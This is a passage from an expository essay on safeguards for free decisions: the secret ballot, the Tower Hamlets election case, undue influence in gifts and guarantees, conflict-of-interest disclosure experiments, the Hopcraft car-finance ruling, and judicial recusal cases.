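A voter who can prove how she voted can sell her vote, and a bully can demand to see the proof. Any feature of a ballot that identifies a choice or a voter can provide such proof. Baland and Robinson cite research on France before 1913, where small differences in the thickness, colour or size of ballot papers let officials work out how people had voted. The officials told local notables, who were often the voters' landlords or employers.

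A vote buyer who gets hold of a blank ballot paper can also mark it and give it to a voter, who puts it in the box and brings him the unmarked paper she received at the polling station. The unmarked paper proves that she used the marked one, and he marks it for the next voter. Fraudulently taking a ballot paper out of a polling station is an offence in Britain.

Electronic voting makes the problem harder because voters reasonably want evidence that the machine recorded their choices correctly. In 1994, the computer scientists Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra called a voting system receipt-free if voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. Ordinary privacy protects voters who want to keep their choices secret, but a receipt-free system must also prevent voters from proving their choices in exchange for money.

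Some designs give the voter a coded record of her ballot. She can check that the code appears on a public list, and anyone can verify that officials counted the listed ballots correctly, but the code does not reveal her choice. Estonia, which allows online voting, uses a simpler protection against people who watch the screen. A voter can vote again later, and only her last vote counts, so a vote buyer who watched her vote can't be sure that it was final. People can also keep their preferences private in other decisions, for instance by not telling an AI adviser which option they already favour.

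### An election voided afterwards

Courts can sometimes undo an election in which these protections failed. In May 2014 Lutfur Rahman won re-election as mayor of Tower Hamlets, a borough in east London, by 37,395 votes to 34,143. Four local voters challenged the result, and the Election Court voided the election in April 2015. Richard Mawrey, the commissioner who tried the case, found that Rahman's agents had cast false votes and committed postal-vote offences. He also found that Rahman had bribed voters through grants to organisations in the Bangladeshi community and had made false statements about his main rival.

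A British election is void if the winner or his agents committed any corrupt practice, such as bribery or voting in someone else's name. The challengers need not show that it affected the result. Mawrey gave the example of a member of parliament who wins by 20,000 votes but would lose the seat for arranging a single bogus one. Without this rule, challengers would have to prove an effect on the result, which ballot secrecy makes very hard. British officials can trace suspect ballot papers for a court, and Mawrey examined some before the trial. Tracing helps to identify forged votes, but it doesn't reveal which votes people cast out of fear.

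Mawrey wrote that the legal effect was as if the election had never taken place, though Rahman had by then governed for eleven months. The remedy still depended on someone acting in time, as with a voidable contract. Nobody had challenged the councillors from Rahman's party, so they kept their seats, apart from one whom Mawrey found personally guilty. The four voters had risked bankruptcy to bring the case and could not afford solicitors. Mawrey called this way of policing elections "obsolete and unfit for purpose".

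Crowds of Rahman's supporters had also shouted at voters outside polling stations. One witness met an elderly woman who said she was too frightened to go in and went home. The privacy of the voting booth could not protect her because she never reached it. Mawrey had no doubt that the crowds' behaviour was intimidation in the ordinary sense, but he reluctantly held that it fell just short of the force or duress that the law then required.

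The most disputed finding was that Rahman was guilty of undue spiritual influence. The law made it an offence to threaten a voter with "spiritual injury". Six days before the election, a newspaper published a letter in Bengali from 101 imams and other religious figures, calling on readers to support Rahman. Mawrey compared it to an 1892 letter from the Catholic Bishop of Meath, in Ireland, after which judges set aside two elections. He relied on an 1870 Irish judgment that allowed a priest to advise and even entreat voters, but not to threaten them with punishment in the next life or call a vote for a particular candidate a sin.

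The comparison is questionable. The bishop had written that no well-informed man could remain a Catholic while he clung to the politics of Charles Stewart Parnell, the late Irish nationalist leader. The imams complained of hostility towards Muslims and praised the borough's progress, but the translation the court used contains no threat of religious punishment. Mawrey read their letter alongside evidence that campaigners had told people it was their religious duty to vote for Rahman. One witness saw a young man in tears after someone told him he would not be a good Muslim unless he voted for Rahman.

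Mawrey also gave weight to the readers, many of whom he described as pious and respectful of religious authority. Judges in ordinary undue influence cases likewise consider how vulnerable a person was. But if judges apply this approach to a whole community, the same letter could be lawful or unlawful depending on a judge's opinion of its readers. *Undue spiritual influence and the permissible interaction of religion and politics* points out that lawmakers had not updated the 1883 form of the offence to reflect modern commitments to freedom of religion and expression. Mawrey took no position on whether to keep the offence, but said it needed clearer wording.

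There is a good reason to have an offence of this kind. A landlord has to find out how his tenant voted before he can punish her, but a believer may think that God sees her ballot. For her q is already 1, so the booth does not protect her from a threat of divine punishment. Punishing a cleric who persuades her that a candidate deserves her vote is much harder to justify, because she then wants to vote for that candidate. A secret ballot does not protect against influence that changes the preference itself.

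According to 11KBW's *Local Government Election Court*, judges later allowed Rahman to challenge the finding of spiritual influence but refused permission on his other grounds. Winning on that point alone would not have lifted his ban on standing for office. Parliament rewrote the law of undue influence in the Elections Act 2022, making intimidation easier to prove. It kept the spiritual offence, which now also covers placing "undue spiritual pressure" on a voter.

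## Independent advice and the law of undue influence

The law of gifts and contracts has its own doctrine of undue influence, which is older and much broader than the election offence. It lets a person undo a transaction if someone else's influence improperly led her to make it. In 1807 Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, said that a court must ask how her intention was produced. Cooling-off periods and secret ballots don't require anyone to ask this. The main safeguard under the doctrine is independent advice before she signs.

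### From trust to a presumption

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, described two kinds of undue influence. The first is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The second arises from a relationship in which one person gains influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it. The person with influence may never need to apply pressure, because the other is already disposed to agree.

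That kind of influence is hard to prove, so courts let the claimant rely on an inference. She first shows that she trusted the other person to look after her affairs, or that he had gained a hold over her. In some relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient, the law presumes that he had influence and doesn't let him deny it. Marriage is not one of these relationships, because husbands and wives often give each other large benefits out of affection.

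She must then show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Lord Justice Lindley's 1887 test was whether a gift was too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. Without this requirement, a child's birthday present to a parent would be suspect. If she proves both points, the court will presume undue influence, which means it will infer that he abused his influence unless he produces evidence that she decided freely. He needs stronger evidence when the transaction was worse for her.

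The woman who ordered a roof after a year of cake and visits from the salesman could probably show that she trusted him. But a new roof at a fair price needs no explanation, so a court would not presume undue influence. If she had left him her house, the court would want to know why. The House of Lords accepts that a person can prove undue influence even when a transaction did her no harm, but she would have to prove it without the presumption.

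Evidence of independent advice is the usual way to rebut the presumption of undue influence. The adviser must clearly explain the transaction and its consequences, but does not have to approve of it. Good advice is evidence that the client knew what she was signing and that she could refuse, but it is much weaker evidence that the decision was her own. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion in Etridge, wrote that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's undue influence. Whether the advice had "an emancipating effect" depends on the facts.

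Suppose an elderly man wants to give his house to his carer. His solicitor explains that he will have no right to live there afterwards. The man repeats this back correctly and says that the carer must have the house. The solicitor now knows that the man understands the gift, but still doesn't know why he wants to make it.

### Miss Allcard's railway stock

The leading case on gifts made under religious influence is *Allcard v. Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887. Miss Allcard inherited money when her father died in 1868. That year her vicar introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood in London, and she formally joined it in 1870. Members took a vow of poverty, followed a rule of obedience and could not seek outside advice without the superior's consent. Over the next few years she gave the superior, Miss Skinner, large sums of money and railway stock.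 She left in 1879 to become a Catholic and sued in 1885. Allen (2022), in *Allcard v Skinner*, values the gifts she wanted back at £10,171, or roughly £1.35 million in 2020 prices.

The trial judge, Mr Justice Kekewich, rejected her claim. He gave most weight to the time when she first learned of the sisterhood's rules. At that time, her brother, a barrister, advised her, and she chose with what the judge called "intelligent intention".

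The appeal concerned two gifts of railway stock from 1874, and the judges looked at Miss Allcard's position when she made them. By then she was living under the rule of obedience and could not freely consult anyone outside the sisterhood. The judges therefore presumed influence, although they found that Miss Skinner had not put excessive pressure on her or used the money for personal gain. Lord Justice Cotton said that courts intervene as a matter of public policy, to prevent people from abusing these relationships, whether or not the recipient has done wrong.

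The trial judge and the appeal judges disagreed about which moment matters. If a free choice at the outset is enough, a person can knowingly join an organisation and lose protection against everything its leaders later ask of her. The Court of Appeal's approach avoids this by requiring a fresh chance to get outside advice when she makes the gift. It still allows gifts made out of sincere devotion. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that people under the most complete influence of religious feeling are free to give their property away. He objected to a gift that benefited the person with religious power over the giver, when the giver had no full opportunity to consult anyone else.

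Miss Allcard still lost. The judges agreed that when she left she could have reclaimed whatever stock Miss Skinner still held, though not money the sisterhood had already spent on its work. But Lindley and Bowen held that her claim was barred by laches, or unreasonable delay, because she had waited six years. They also relied on acquiescence, because she had in effect accepted the gifts after she was free to challenge them. Cotton disagreed and would have let her recover the remaining stock.

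The majority counted the delay from her departure, which gave the influence a clear end date. Slower and less formal influence may not have one. Even her date is open to question, because The Spectator reported in February 1887 that her first Catholic director had dissuaded her from reclaiming the money. On that account, she left one religious superior and then followed another's advice about whether to sue.

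### What a bank and a solicitor must do

The eight appeals in Etridge concerned wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. The husbands had allegedly exerted the influence, but the banks wanted to enforce the agreements. The House of Lords had held in an earlier case, *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, that a bank could lose its security if it ought to have recognised the risk of undue influence and did nothing about it. In Etridge the judges simplified the test. A bank must act whenever the relationship between the debtor and the surety (the person who promises to pay the debtor's debt) is not commercial, so its staff don't have to assess anyone's marriage.

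The bank first writes directly to the wife. It tells her that it needs written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, so that she cannot later dispute that the documents bind her. She chooses the solicitor. The bank then sends the solicitor financial information, including how much the husband already owes and the terms of the new loan, and it must pass on any suspicion that the husband has misled or pressured her.

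The solicitor meets the wife face to face without her husband. He has to explain in plain language that she could lose her home and go bankrupt. He discusses what else the couple could use to repay the loan, and he makes clear that the decision is hers alone. She may want him to negotiate terms, such as a limit on the amount she guarantees. He sends the confirmation only if she authorises it.

The Court of Appeal had required a solicitor to satisfy himself that his client was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if he wasn't satisfied. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far, because solicitors lack the means to investigate a marriage, the questions would outrage many wives, and the family would pay for an inquiry that settled nothing. A solicitor should refuse to act only where it is "glaringly obvious" that the wife is being grievously wronged, and otherwise she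 may enter a bad bargain if she wants to.

Lord Nicholls also allowed the husband's solicitor to advise the wife, mainly to save money, although he accepted that such a solicitor might unconsciously put her interests second. By 1988 one large bank, National Westminster, was already instructing its managers to require a solicitor who was not also acting for the borrower.

Lord Nicholls acknowledged that only a ban on such guarantees could ensure that no wife signed under undue influence. The steps this scheme requires reduce that risk, but they don't reveal whether a particular husband has pressured his wife. If he has, the bank can still normally enforce the guarantee once her solicitor confirms having advised her, unless the bank knew or should have known that something was wrong. If the advice was poor, she has to sue the solicitor. The advice therefore protects a lender who behaved reasonably,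 even when it didn't free the wife from her husband's influence.

Mrs Etridge lost because the trial judge had found that her husband did not in fact exert undue influence over her, so the quality of the advice she received made no difference.

### Signing against advice

The High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) concerned a woman who twice ignored excellent advice. Ms Thorne and Mr Kennedy (both pseudonyms) met through a website in 2006. She was 36, came from Eastern Europe and had no substantial assets. He was a 67-year-old Australian property developer worth at least $18 million. He told her early on that she would have to "sign paper" if they married, because his money was for his children. She moved to Australia to live with him in February 2007, and they planned to marry on 30 September.

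Eleven days before the wedding, he told her they were going to see solicitors about an agreement. He said there would be no wedding if she didn't sign. Her parents and sister had already flown in at his expense, and her dress was ready. The next day he drove her to an independent family law specialist, Ms Harrison, and waited in the car.

Ms Thorne then learned that under the agreement she would get nothing if they separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later without having had children. Harrison called that sum "piteously small". She advised in writing that the agreement protected only Mr Kennedy's interests, and told Ms Thorne not to sign it. Ms Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement Harrison had ever seen. Harrison obtained a few small changes to what Ms Thorne would receive if Mr Kennedy died, and Ms Thorne signed four days before the wedding.

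In November the couple had to sign a second agreement on almost the same terms. Harrison again urged her to refuse. Mr Kennedy phoned during the meeting to ask how much longer she would be, and she signed that day. They separated in 2011.

The trial judge set both agreements aside, an appeal court reversed her decision, and the High Court restored it. The High Court declined to presume undue influence between engaged couples, because people become engaged in such varied circumstances. Five of the seven judges instead found direct evidence of it, and accepted that Ms Thorne had felt powerless to do anything except sign. She depended on Mr Kennedy for everything and had no permanent right to stay in the country. She was also committed to the relationship, hoped for a child and was about to marry in public.

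They also treated her rejection of the advice as evidence in her favour. If someone knowingly signs an agreement that is grossly unreasonable even by the standards of prenuptial agreements, a court may infer that the person was not choosing freely. The appeal court had reasoned instead that she accepted his wish to protect his children's inheritance and wasn't concerned about what she would get on separation.

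Justice Gordon agreed that the agreements could not stand but rejected the finding of undue influence. She thought Ms Thorne understood the terms, wanted the marriage and correctly saw that she could have it only by signing. Having few options did not mean anyone had impaired her will. Gordon relied instead on unconscionable conduct, which concerns the stronger party's behaviour. Mr Kennedy had largely created Ms Thorne's weak position and then took advantage of it. Barnett, in *Thorn in the Side of Prenuptial Agreements?*, notes that Justice Nettle also decided the case on that ground alone.

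Gordon is right that advice can't supply a missing alternative. Harrison could tell her client how bad the agreement was, but she couldn't give her a visa or somewhere to live. But the majority is supported by the finding that Ms Thorne never considered that Mr Kennedy might leave, although Harrison explained what would happen if he did. She could follow the explanation without applying it to her own marriage, which suggests that her trust in him had affected her judgment as well as her options.

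The decision is in some tension with Lord Nicholls's view that an adult may make a bad bargain for her own reasons. A court can respect that freedom and still be suspicious of a very one-sided agreement that followed an ultimatum days before a wedding. But the decision creates a problem for anyone who relies on advice to make an agreement secure, because a more forceful objection from the adviser may strengthen the client's later case for escaping it.

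### Older workers and organ donors

Legislators sometimes avoid these inquiries into a person's state of mind by requiring the same steps in every case. The US Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 does this for employers who want a departing worker aged 40 or over to waive age-discrimination claims. The waiver must be understandable, mention her rights under the age-discrimination law and offer something she was not already owed. The employer must advise her in writing to consult a lawyer and give her at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 if it is part of a group programme. She can revoke the waiver within seven days of signing.

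An employer who skips a step can't enforce the waiver against an age-discrimination claim. In *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998), the United States Supreme Court let a woman sue even though she had kept her severance pay. Her employer had given her only 14 days to consider the release and no time to revoke it, and the release did not mention the age-discrimination statute. She didn't have to prove that anyone had pressured her. The fixed steps give workers and employers useful certainty, but the employer only has to recommend consulting a lawyer, and a worker who can't afford one gets little more than time to think.

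Living organ donors need stronger protection before they decide, because a donor can't get a kidney back. Medicare rules adopted in 2007 require American hospitals that transplant organs from living donors to provide each donor with an independent advocate. The advocate must not routinely take part in transplant work, but often works for the hospital that will perform the transplant. She advises the donor, protects the donor's interests and has to make sure that the decision is informed and free from coercion. This comes close to the duty that Lord Nicholls thought unreasonable for solicitors, but it is easier to justify for surgery that has no medical benefit for the donor than for a routine business loan.

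Many transplant teams also help a reluctant relative refuse by telling the family only that she is not a suitable donor, so she doesn't have to defend her decision at home. The solicitors in Etridge and Thorne could offer nothing similar, and a wife who refused to sign would still have had to explain herself to her husband.

### Advice in practice

The advice clients received often fell well short of what the law assumed. Mrs Wallace, one of the wives in Etridge, said she spent three or four minutes in the office of the bank's own solicitor and signed where he told her to. In Mrs Harris's case, the bank noticed after about nine months that it had never received confirmation of independent advice and asked the solicitors for it. The partner who read the letter commented, "I do not think that independent legal advice was given." Lord Hobhouse, another of the judges, concluded that solicitors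 had too often provided a formality or merely reinforced the husband's wishes.

No court had yet tested Mrs Wallace's account at a trial, and cases that reach the highest court are not typical. The Law Society's *Undue influence*, guidance from the professional body for English solicitors, does suggest a wider problem. It attributes many negligence claims to solicitors who saw their role as little more than a formality. But those claims come from transactions that went wrong, so they can't show how common poor advice was.

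*Sexually Transmitted Debt* (1997), by the legal scholar Belinda Fehlberg, draws on interviews with a small number of English sureties, mostly women who had guaranteed a partner's business debts. She found that they often signed out of commitment to the relationship or because they saw no real choice, and that legal advice, when they had any, seldom changed the outcome. Her interviews took place before Etridge, so they can't show whether the newer procedure works better. They suggest that improving the explanation would not have been enough for many of these women.

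Defenders of independent advice can reply that courts and researchers mostly see its failures. A woman who refuses to sign a guarantee after talking to a solicitor has nothing to challenge in court, and a husband who knows that his wife will get advice may never ask her to sign. Both are plausible, but nobody can tell from court records how often they happen.

The case for deterrence is strongest where the influence depends on a lie. Mrs Moore said that her husband got her to sign a loan application in blank, and he then filled in parts of it fraudulently. That would be much harder if the lender had to write to her and send the true figures to a solicitor she had chosen. Lord Bingham, the senior judge in Etridge, thought the new steps would virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but he claimed only that they would reduce the risk of coercion to an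 acceptable level. An adviser, whether a solicitor or a second AI system, has even less to correct when the client knows the facts and sincerely wants what the other party wants her to want.

Advice also creates a record, which can help either side. In another of the Etridge appeals, a wife sued the solicitors who had advised her before she guaranteed her husband's debts. She lost because she couldn't give reliable evidence of what they had said or contradict the solicitor's note of the meeting. Ms Thorne won partly because Harrison had written down that her client was under stress and seemed to be signing only to save the wedding. A certificate that records only that the client understood the document mostly protects the party who asked for it. A later court could learn much more from a note of who first suggested the transaction, how long the client had wanted it and what would happen if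 she refused.

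## Disclosure of interests and recusal

Many people in positions of trust have a conflict of interest, which is an interest that could pull against the duty they owe to other people. For example, a financial adviser may earn commission on the fund she recommends, and a councillor may own land beside a proposed road. A conflict doesn't prove misconduct, since the adviser may have picked the best fund anyway.

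The usual remedy for a conflict of interest begins with disclosure. An adviser who earns a commission tells her client about it, and the client can agree to carry on or go to someone else. Such consent is often not enough when a decision needs public confidence, as a judge's ruling does. The decision-maker then has to withdraw, or recuse herself. If she neither obtains informed consent nor withdraws, a court may later set the result aside.

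### Commission on a car loan

Most people in Britain buy their cars on credit. The customer agrees a price with a dealer, who then arranges a loan from a finance company that pays the dealer a commission. Many customers never heard about the commission, or learned only that the dealer might receive one. Some sued the lenders, arguing that the commissions were bribes, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal decided for the customers in all three cases before it.

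The Supreme Court reversed most of that decision in August 2025. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), a payment counts as a bribe in this part of the law only if the recipient is a fiduciary, someone who has undertaken to act for another person with single-minded loyalty. Trustees and company directors are fiduciaries, but a car dealer normally isn't, because any customer can see that he wants to make a profitable sale, and he doesn't give up that aim by offering to find her a loan.

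The rules for fiduciaries are strict. According to the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *Hopcraft v Close Bros Ltd* (2025), the only defence to a bribery claim is that the client gave fully informed consent after learning all the material facts. Telling her that there may be a commission isn't enough. Wilberforce Chambers explain that, after the ruling, a half-secret commission is as much a bribe as a fully secret one. Bristows' *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd* quotes an 1899 judgment in which Lord Justice Chitty called secrecy, rather than the money, the "real evil" of bribery. A client who knows about the payment can decide whether to go on with the transaction or try to get out of it.

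One customer, Mr Johnson, won on a different ground, under a consumer credit law that lets courts intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. The commission on his loan was 25% of the sum he borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit (interest and fees). The documents suggested that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders to suit his needs, when this lender actually had a right of first refusal. His failure to read the documents counted against him, but the judges doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read and understand such details. They awarded him the commission with interest.

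Under the ruling, the strongest protection depends on the role an adviser has agreed to play. A customer might trust a dealer as completely as Miss Allcard trusted her superior, but the dealer doesn't become a fiduciary just because he can influence her decision. She would have to rely on another law, under which a hidden commission doesn't always make a loan unfair. Britain's financial regulator later said it would consult on compensation for borrowers, and in *Supreme Court Ruling in Hopcraft v Wrench and Johnson v FirstRand Bank*, Proskauer expected the scheme to cover agreements from as far back as 2007.

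### The coin-jar experiments

The law on commissions assumes that a client who knows about a conflict can protect herself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this assumption with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain describes the experiment in more detail in his doctoral dissertation of the same title.

The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars of money for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed how much it held. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

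Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurate guesses. A guess within 50 cents of the true value earned $5, and the payment fell in steps to nothing for guesses more than $5 off. In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate guess. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Estimators in only one of these two groups saw a note, in large bold type under the advice, explaining that the adviser gained from high guesses.

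| Average across the six jars | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

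Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested values about $3.30 above their own private estimates. Disclosure raised this exaggeration to about $7.10. Estimators who read the disclosure may have been warier, since the average gap between the advice and their guess was about $2.50 larger, though not statistically significantly so. But the advice had gone up by $4, so any extra caution didn't make up for the increase. These estimators made larger errors than those who had received no warning.

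Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed a conflict. An adviser who expects her listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows about her conflict, which Cain calls moral licensing. The coin-jar results can't separate these motives because both produce higher numbers. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on them.

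Listeners discount biased advice too little partly because they can't tell how much a particular adviser has distorted the truth. Numbers also influence people who have good reason to ignore them. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

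The coin-jar study shows less clearly that estimators were harmed than that advisers exaggerated. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People also tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes close to the truth by accident. The loss from disclosure was clearer when Cain compared the guesses with the private estimates of advisers who had no conflict.

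A second experiment dealt with this problem by asking 261 people about something they could judge more accurately, the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. Even so, Cain found effects on earnings similar to those in the first study.

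### Following advice one distrusts

A client may see that advice is biased and still follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired strangers and had one person in each pair choose between two lotteries, A and B. Each lottery used a die roll to award one of six small prizes, such as a gift card or chocolate bar. In a pre-test, 98% of people preferred A. The other person, the adviser, gave the chooser a written recommendation and watched them decide. Advisers with a conflict of interest received a prize only if the chooser took B.

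The share of choosers who took B rose from 42% when the adviser didn't mention the conflict to 76% when the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about rejecting the recommendation. A second experiment made A much more attractive by adding prizes such as a $50 voucher. Even then, 75% chose B with disclosure, compared with 30% without it.

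Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a beggar's request. Once both people know that the adviser gains only if the other person chooses B, choosing A means openly refusing to help the adviser. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain describe a related worry, that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like accusing the adviser of bias. People had this worry even when the law required the disclosure.

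Four changes to the procedure reduced the pressure:

- **An outside source.** When choosers learned of the conflict from the researchers' instructions, 53% took B, compared with 75% when the adviser told them.
- **An adviser who doesn't know.** In another experiment, the share taking B was 77% after a personal disclosure. It was 60% when the warning came from the researchers and the adviser knew about it, and 43% when the adviser didn't know.
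- **A private decision.** When the adviser left before the choice, 42% of choosers took B after a disclosure.
- **A chance to reconsider.** Of those who heard a disclosure and chose in front of the adviser, 71% took B. The adviser then left, the researchers offered them another choice, and the share fell to 41%.

Privacy didn't remove the pressure completely. Among people who chose in private, only 12% took B when the adviser hadn't disclosed a conflict, and more did when the adviser had. The adviser would still learn the result a few days later from whether a voucher arrived. The private choice is like a voting booth, and the chance to reconsider is like a very short cooling-off period. Both helped because the choosers preferred A all along.

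The stakes in these experiments were small, so the choosers lost little by giving in. Sah and colleagues expect the pressure to be stronger when a client and adviser have an ongoing relationship. This is plausible, because the client has more to lose by offending the adviser, but the experiments tested only strangers.

Disclosure can also make people trust an adviser more. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise. Readers who thought carefully about the disclosure were less likely to do so. A disclosure label on an AI system's recommendations might increase trust in the same way.

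### Advisers who turn the conflict down

The advisers in the coin-jar and lottery experiments could not avoid their conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) compared this situation with one in which advisers could refuse them. They showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in. Each adviser then advised someone who could see only nine of the dots and would win $5 for an estimate within ten of the true number.

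In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the estimate was too high, and disclosure again backfired. Advice averaged 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without it. In the second, advisers could choose between earning $5 for an accurate estimate and earning $10 if the estimate was at least 100 dots too high. The share who accepted the conflict of interest was 63% when their choice would stay hidden and 33% when they would have to disclose it.

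Disclosure helped the people receiving the advice. The average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure but only 8 with it, and the share of recipients who won the $5 rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict when it would stay hidden and 16% when disclosure was compulsory. When advisers could choose whether to disclose, 23% accepted it, but the researchers told the recipient whenever an adviser chose not to disclose.

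This is the strongest evidence for compulsory disclosure, but the benefit came mainly from advisers who refused the conflict. In the second experiment, the 17 advisers who accepted and disclosed it still gave advice that was 52 dots too high on average. Advisers who refused earned only about $1.50 less on average than those who accepted, and most gave ethical reasons for refusing. A doctor can refuse a drug company's lunch at a similar cost, but a car dealer who depends on commission would have to change his business to avoid the conflict. Sah and colleagues cite research on doctors' prescribing suggesting that disclosure laws are unlikely to have a large effect.

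In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that some experiments find disclosure helpful, especially where advisers face sanctions or listeners get feedback. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who prescribes her sponsor's drug probably believes it is the right one, so her patient has no obvious lie to correct for.

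*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) proposes that policy should move from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them. Recusal resolves a conflict by giving the decision to someone else.

### Judges with a stake in the case

In the 1840s William Dimes, a landowner, was fighting a canal company in the English courts. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, upheld an order in the company's favour. He owned several thousand pounds' worth of its shares, which Dimes didn't know. In *Dimes v Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set his decision aside. Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham, but that no man may be a judge in his own cause. The Lords then considered the dispute themselves and also decided for the company.

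*Pinochet (No 2)* (1999) extended this rule to a judge with no money at stake. In November 1998 the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from extradition to Spain. Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against immunity. Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled, and he hadn't told Pinochet's lawyers. The lawyers didn't claim he was actually biased, but the Lords set the ruling aside because he was closely connected with a party that was promoting a cause in the case. A new panel of seven judges again allowed extradition, though on much narrower grounds.

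A financial interest in the outcome disqualifies an English judge automatically. For looser connections, such as a friendship with a witness, English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. Neither test requires proof that the connection influenced the judge.

Courts have practical reasons for asking whether a judge appears biased. Nobody can observe how a judge reached her decision, and she may not know herself whether an interest affected it. To investigate, another court would have to question her about private deliberations and perhaps call her a liar. A losing party also needs some reason to accept the result, and he can see that the judge owns shares in his opponent but not what motivated her.

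The United States Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an election in *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his companies. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Only $1,000 of this went directly to Benjamin's campaign. Almost $2.5 million went to a group that opposed the sitting judge, and Blankenship spent just over $500,000 on his own advertising and mailings.

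Benjamin won the election, refused several requests to withdraw from the case, and voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the verdict. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he should have withdrawn. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the constitutional right to a fair trial doesn't depend on proof of actual bias. A serious risk of bias was enough, and Blankenship had created one by playing a disproportionate part in the election while the appeal was approaching.

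Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, listed 40 questions that the majority had left open, including how much spending is too much. He feared that litigants would make groundless accusations of bias, which would damage public confidence in judges more than a few doubtful cases would. His concern about vagueness is reasonable, because a rule about share ownership is much easier to apply than one about disproportionate influence. But a test of actual bias would be even harder to apply, since the main evidence would be the judge's own account of his motives.

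Massey won again when the West Virginia court reheard the appeal without Benjamin. In Dimes, Pinochet and Caperton, the side that had benefited from the conflict also won the second hearing, although Pinochet's opponents won less than before. These results give some support to the complaint that rules based on appearance can cause long delays while changing the outcome little, but they don't show that the first hearings were fair.

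### Judging one's own bias

In many American courts, the judge whose impartiality is in question is the first person to rule on it, and sometimes the only one. Rachlinski and colleagues (2009), in *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?*, asked 36 judges at a conference to compare themselves with the others at avoiding racial prejudice. All but one put themselves in the better half, so at least 17 must have been wrong. The group was small and the question concerned race, not financial interests, but the result suggests that judges can examine their own motives and miss a bias.

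Cain reviews research suggesting that bias from a conflict of interest is more often unintentional than deliberate. People often think of such a conflict as a temptation to cheat, and someone who knows she hasn't cheated may conclude that it didn't affect her. Similarly, patients accept that gifts might influence doctors in general, but few can imagine that their own doctor is affected.

In the lottery experiments, an adviser whose chooser took lottery B could privately pick either lottery for himself. Only 33% of advisers whose conflict had stayed hidden picked A, the better one, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it. Sah and colleagues think the first group may have been trying to convince themselves their advice had been honest. The experiment with higher stakes showed the same pattern, but it wasn't statistically significant.

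If people judge their own bias poorly, someone else should decide whether they must withdraw. A colleague or another court can do this for judges, though colleagues may be reluctant to embarrass each other. Disclosure is harder to delegate, because an outsider often can't discover an interest that its owner thinks too trivial to mention. Rules that list particular interests, such as any shares in a party to the case, leave less to personal judgment in both decisions.

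### Delaware's safe harbours

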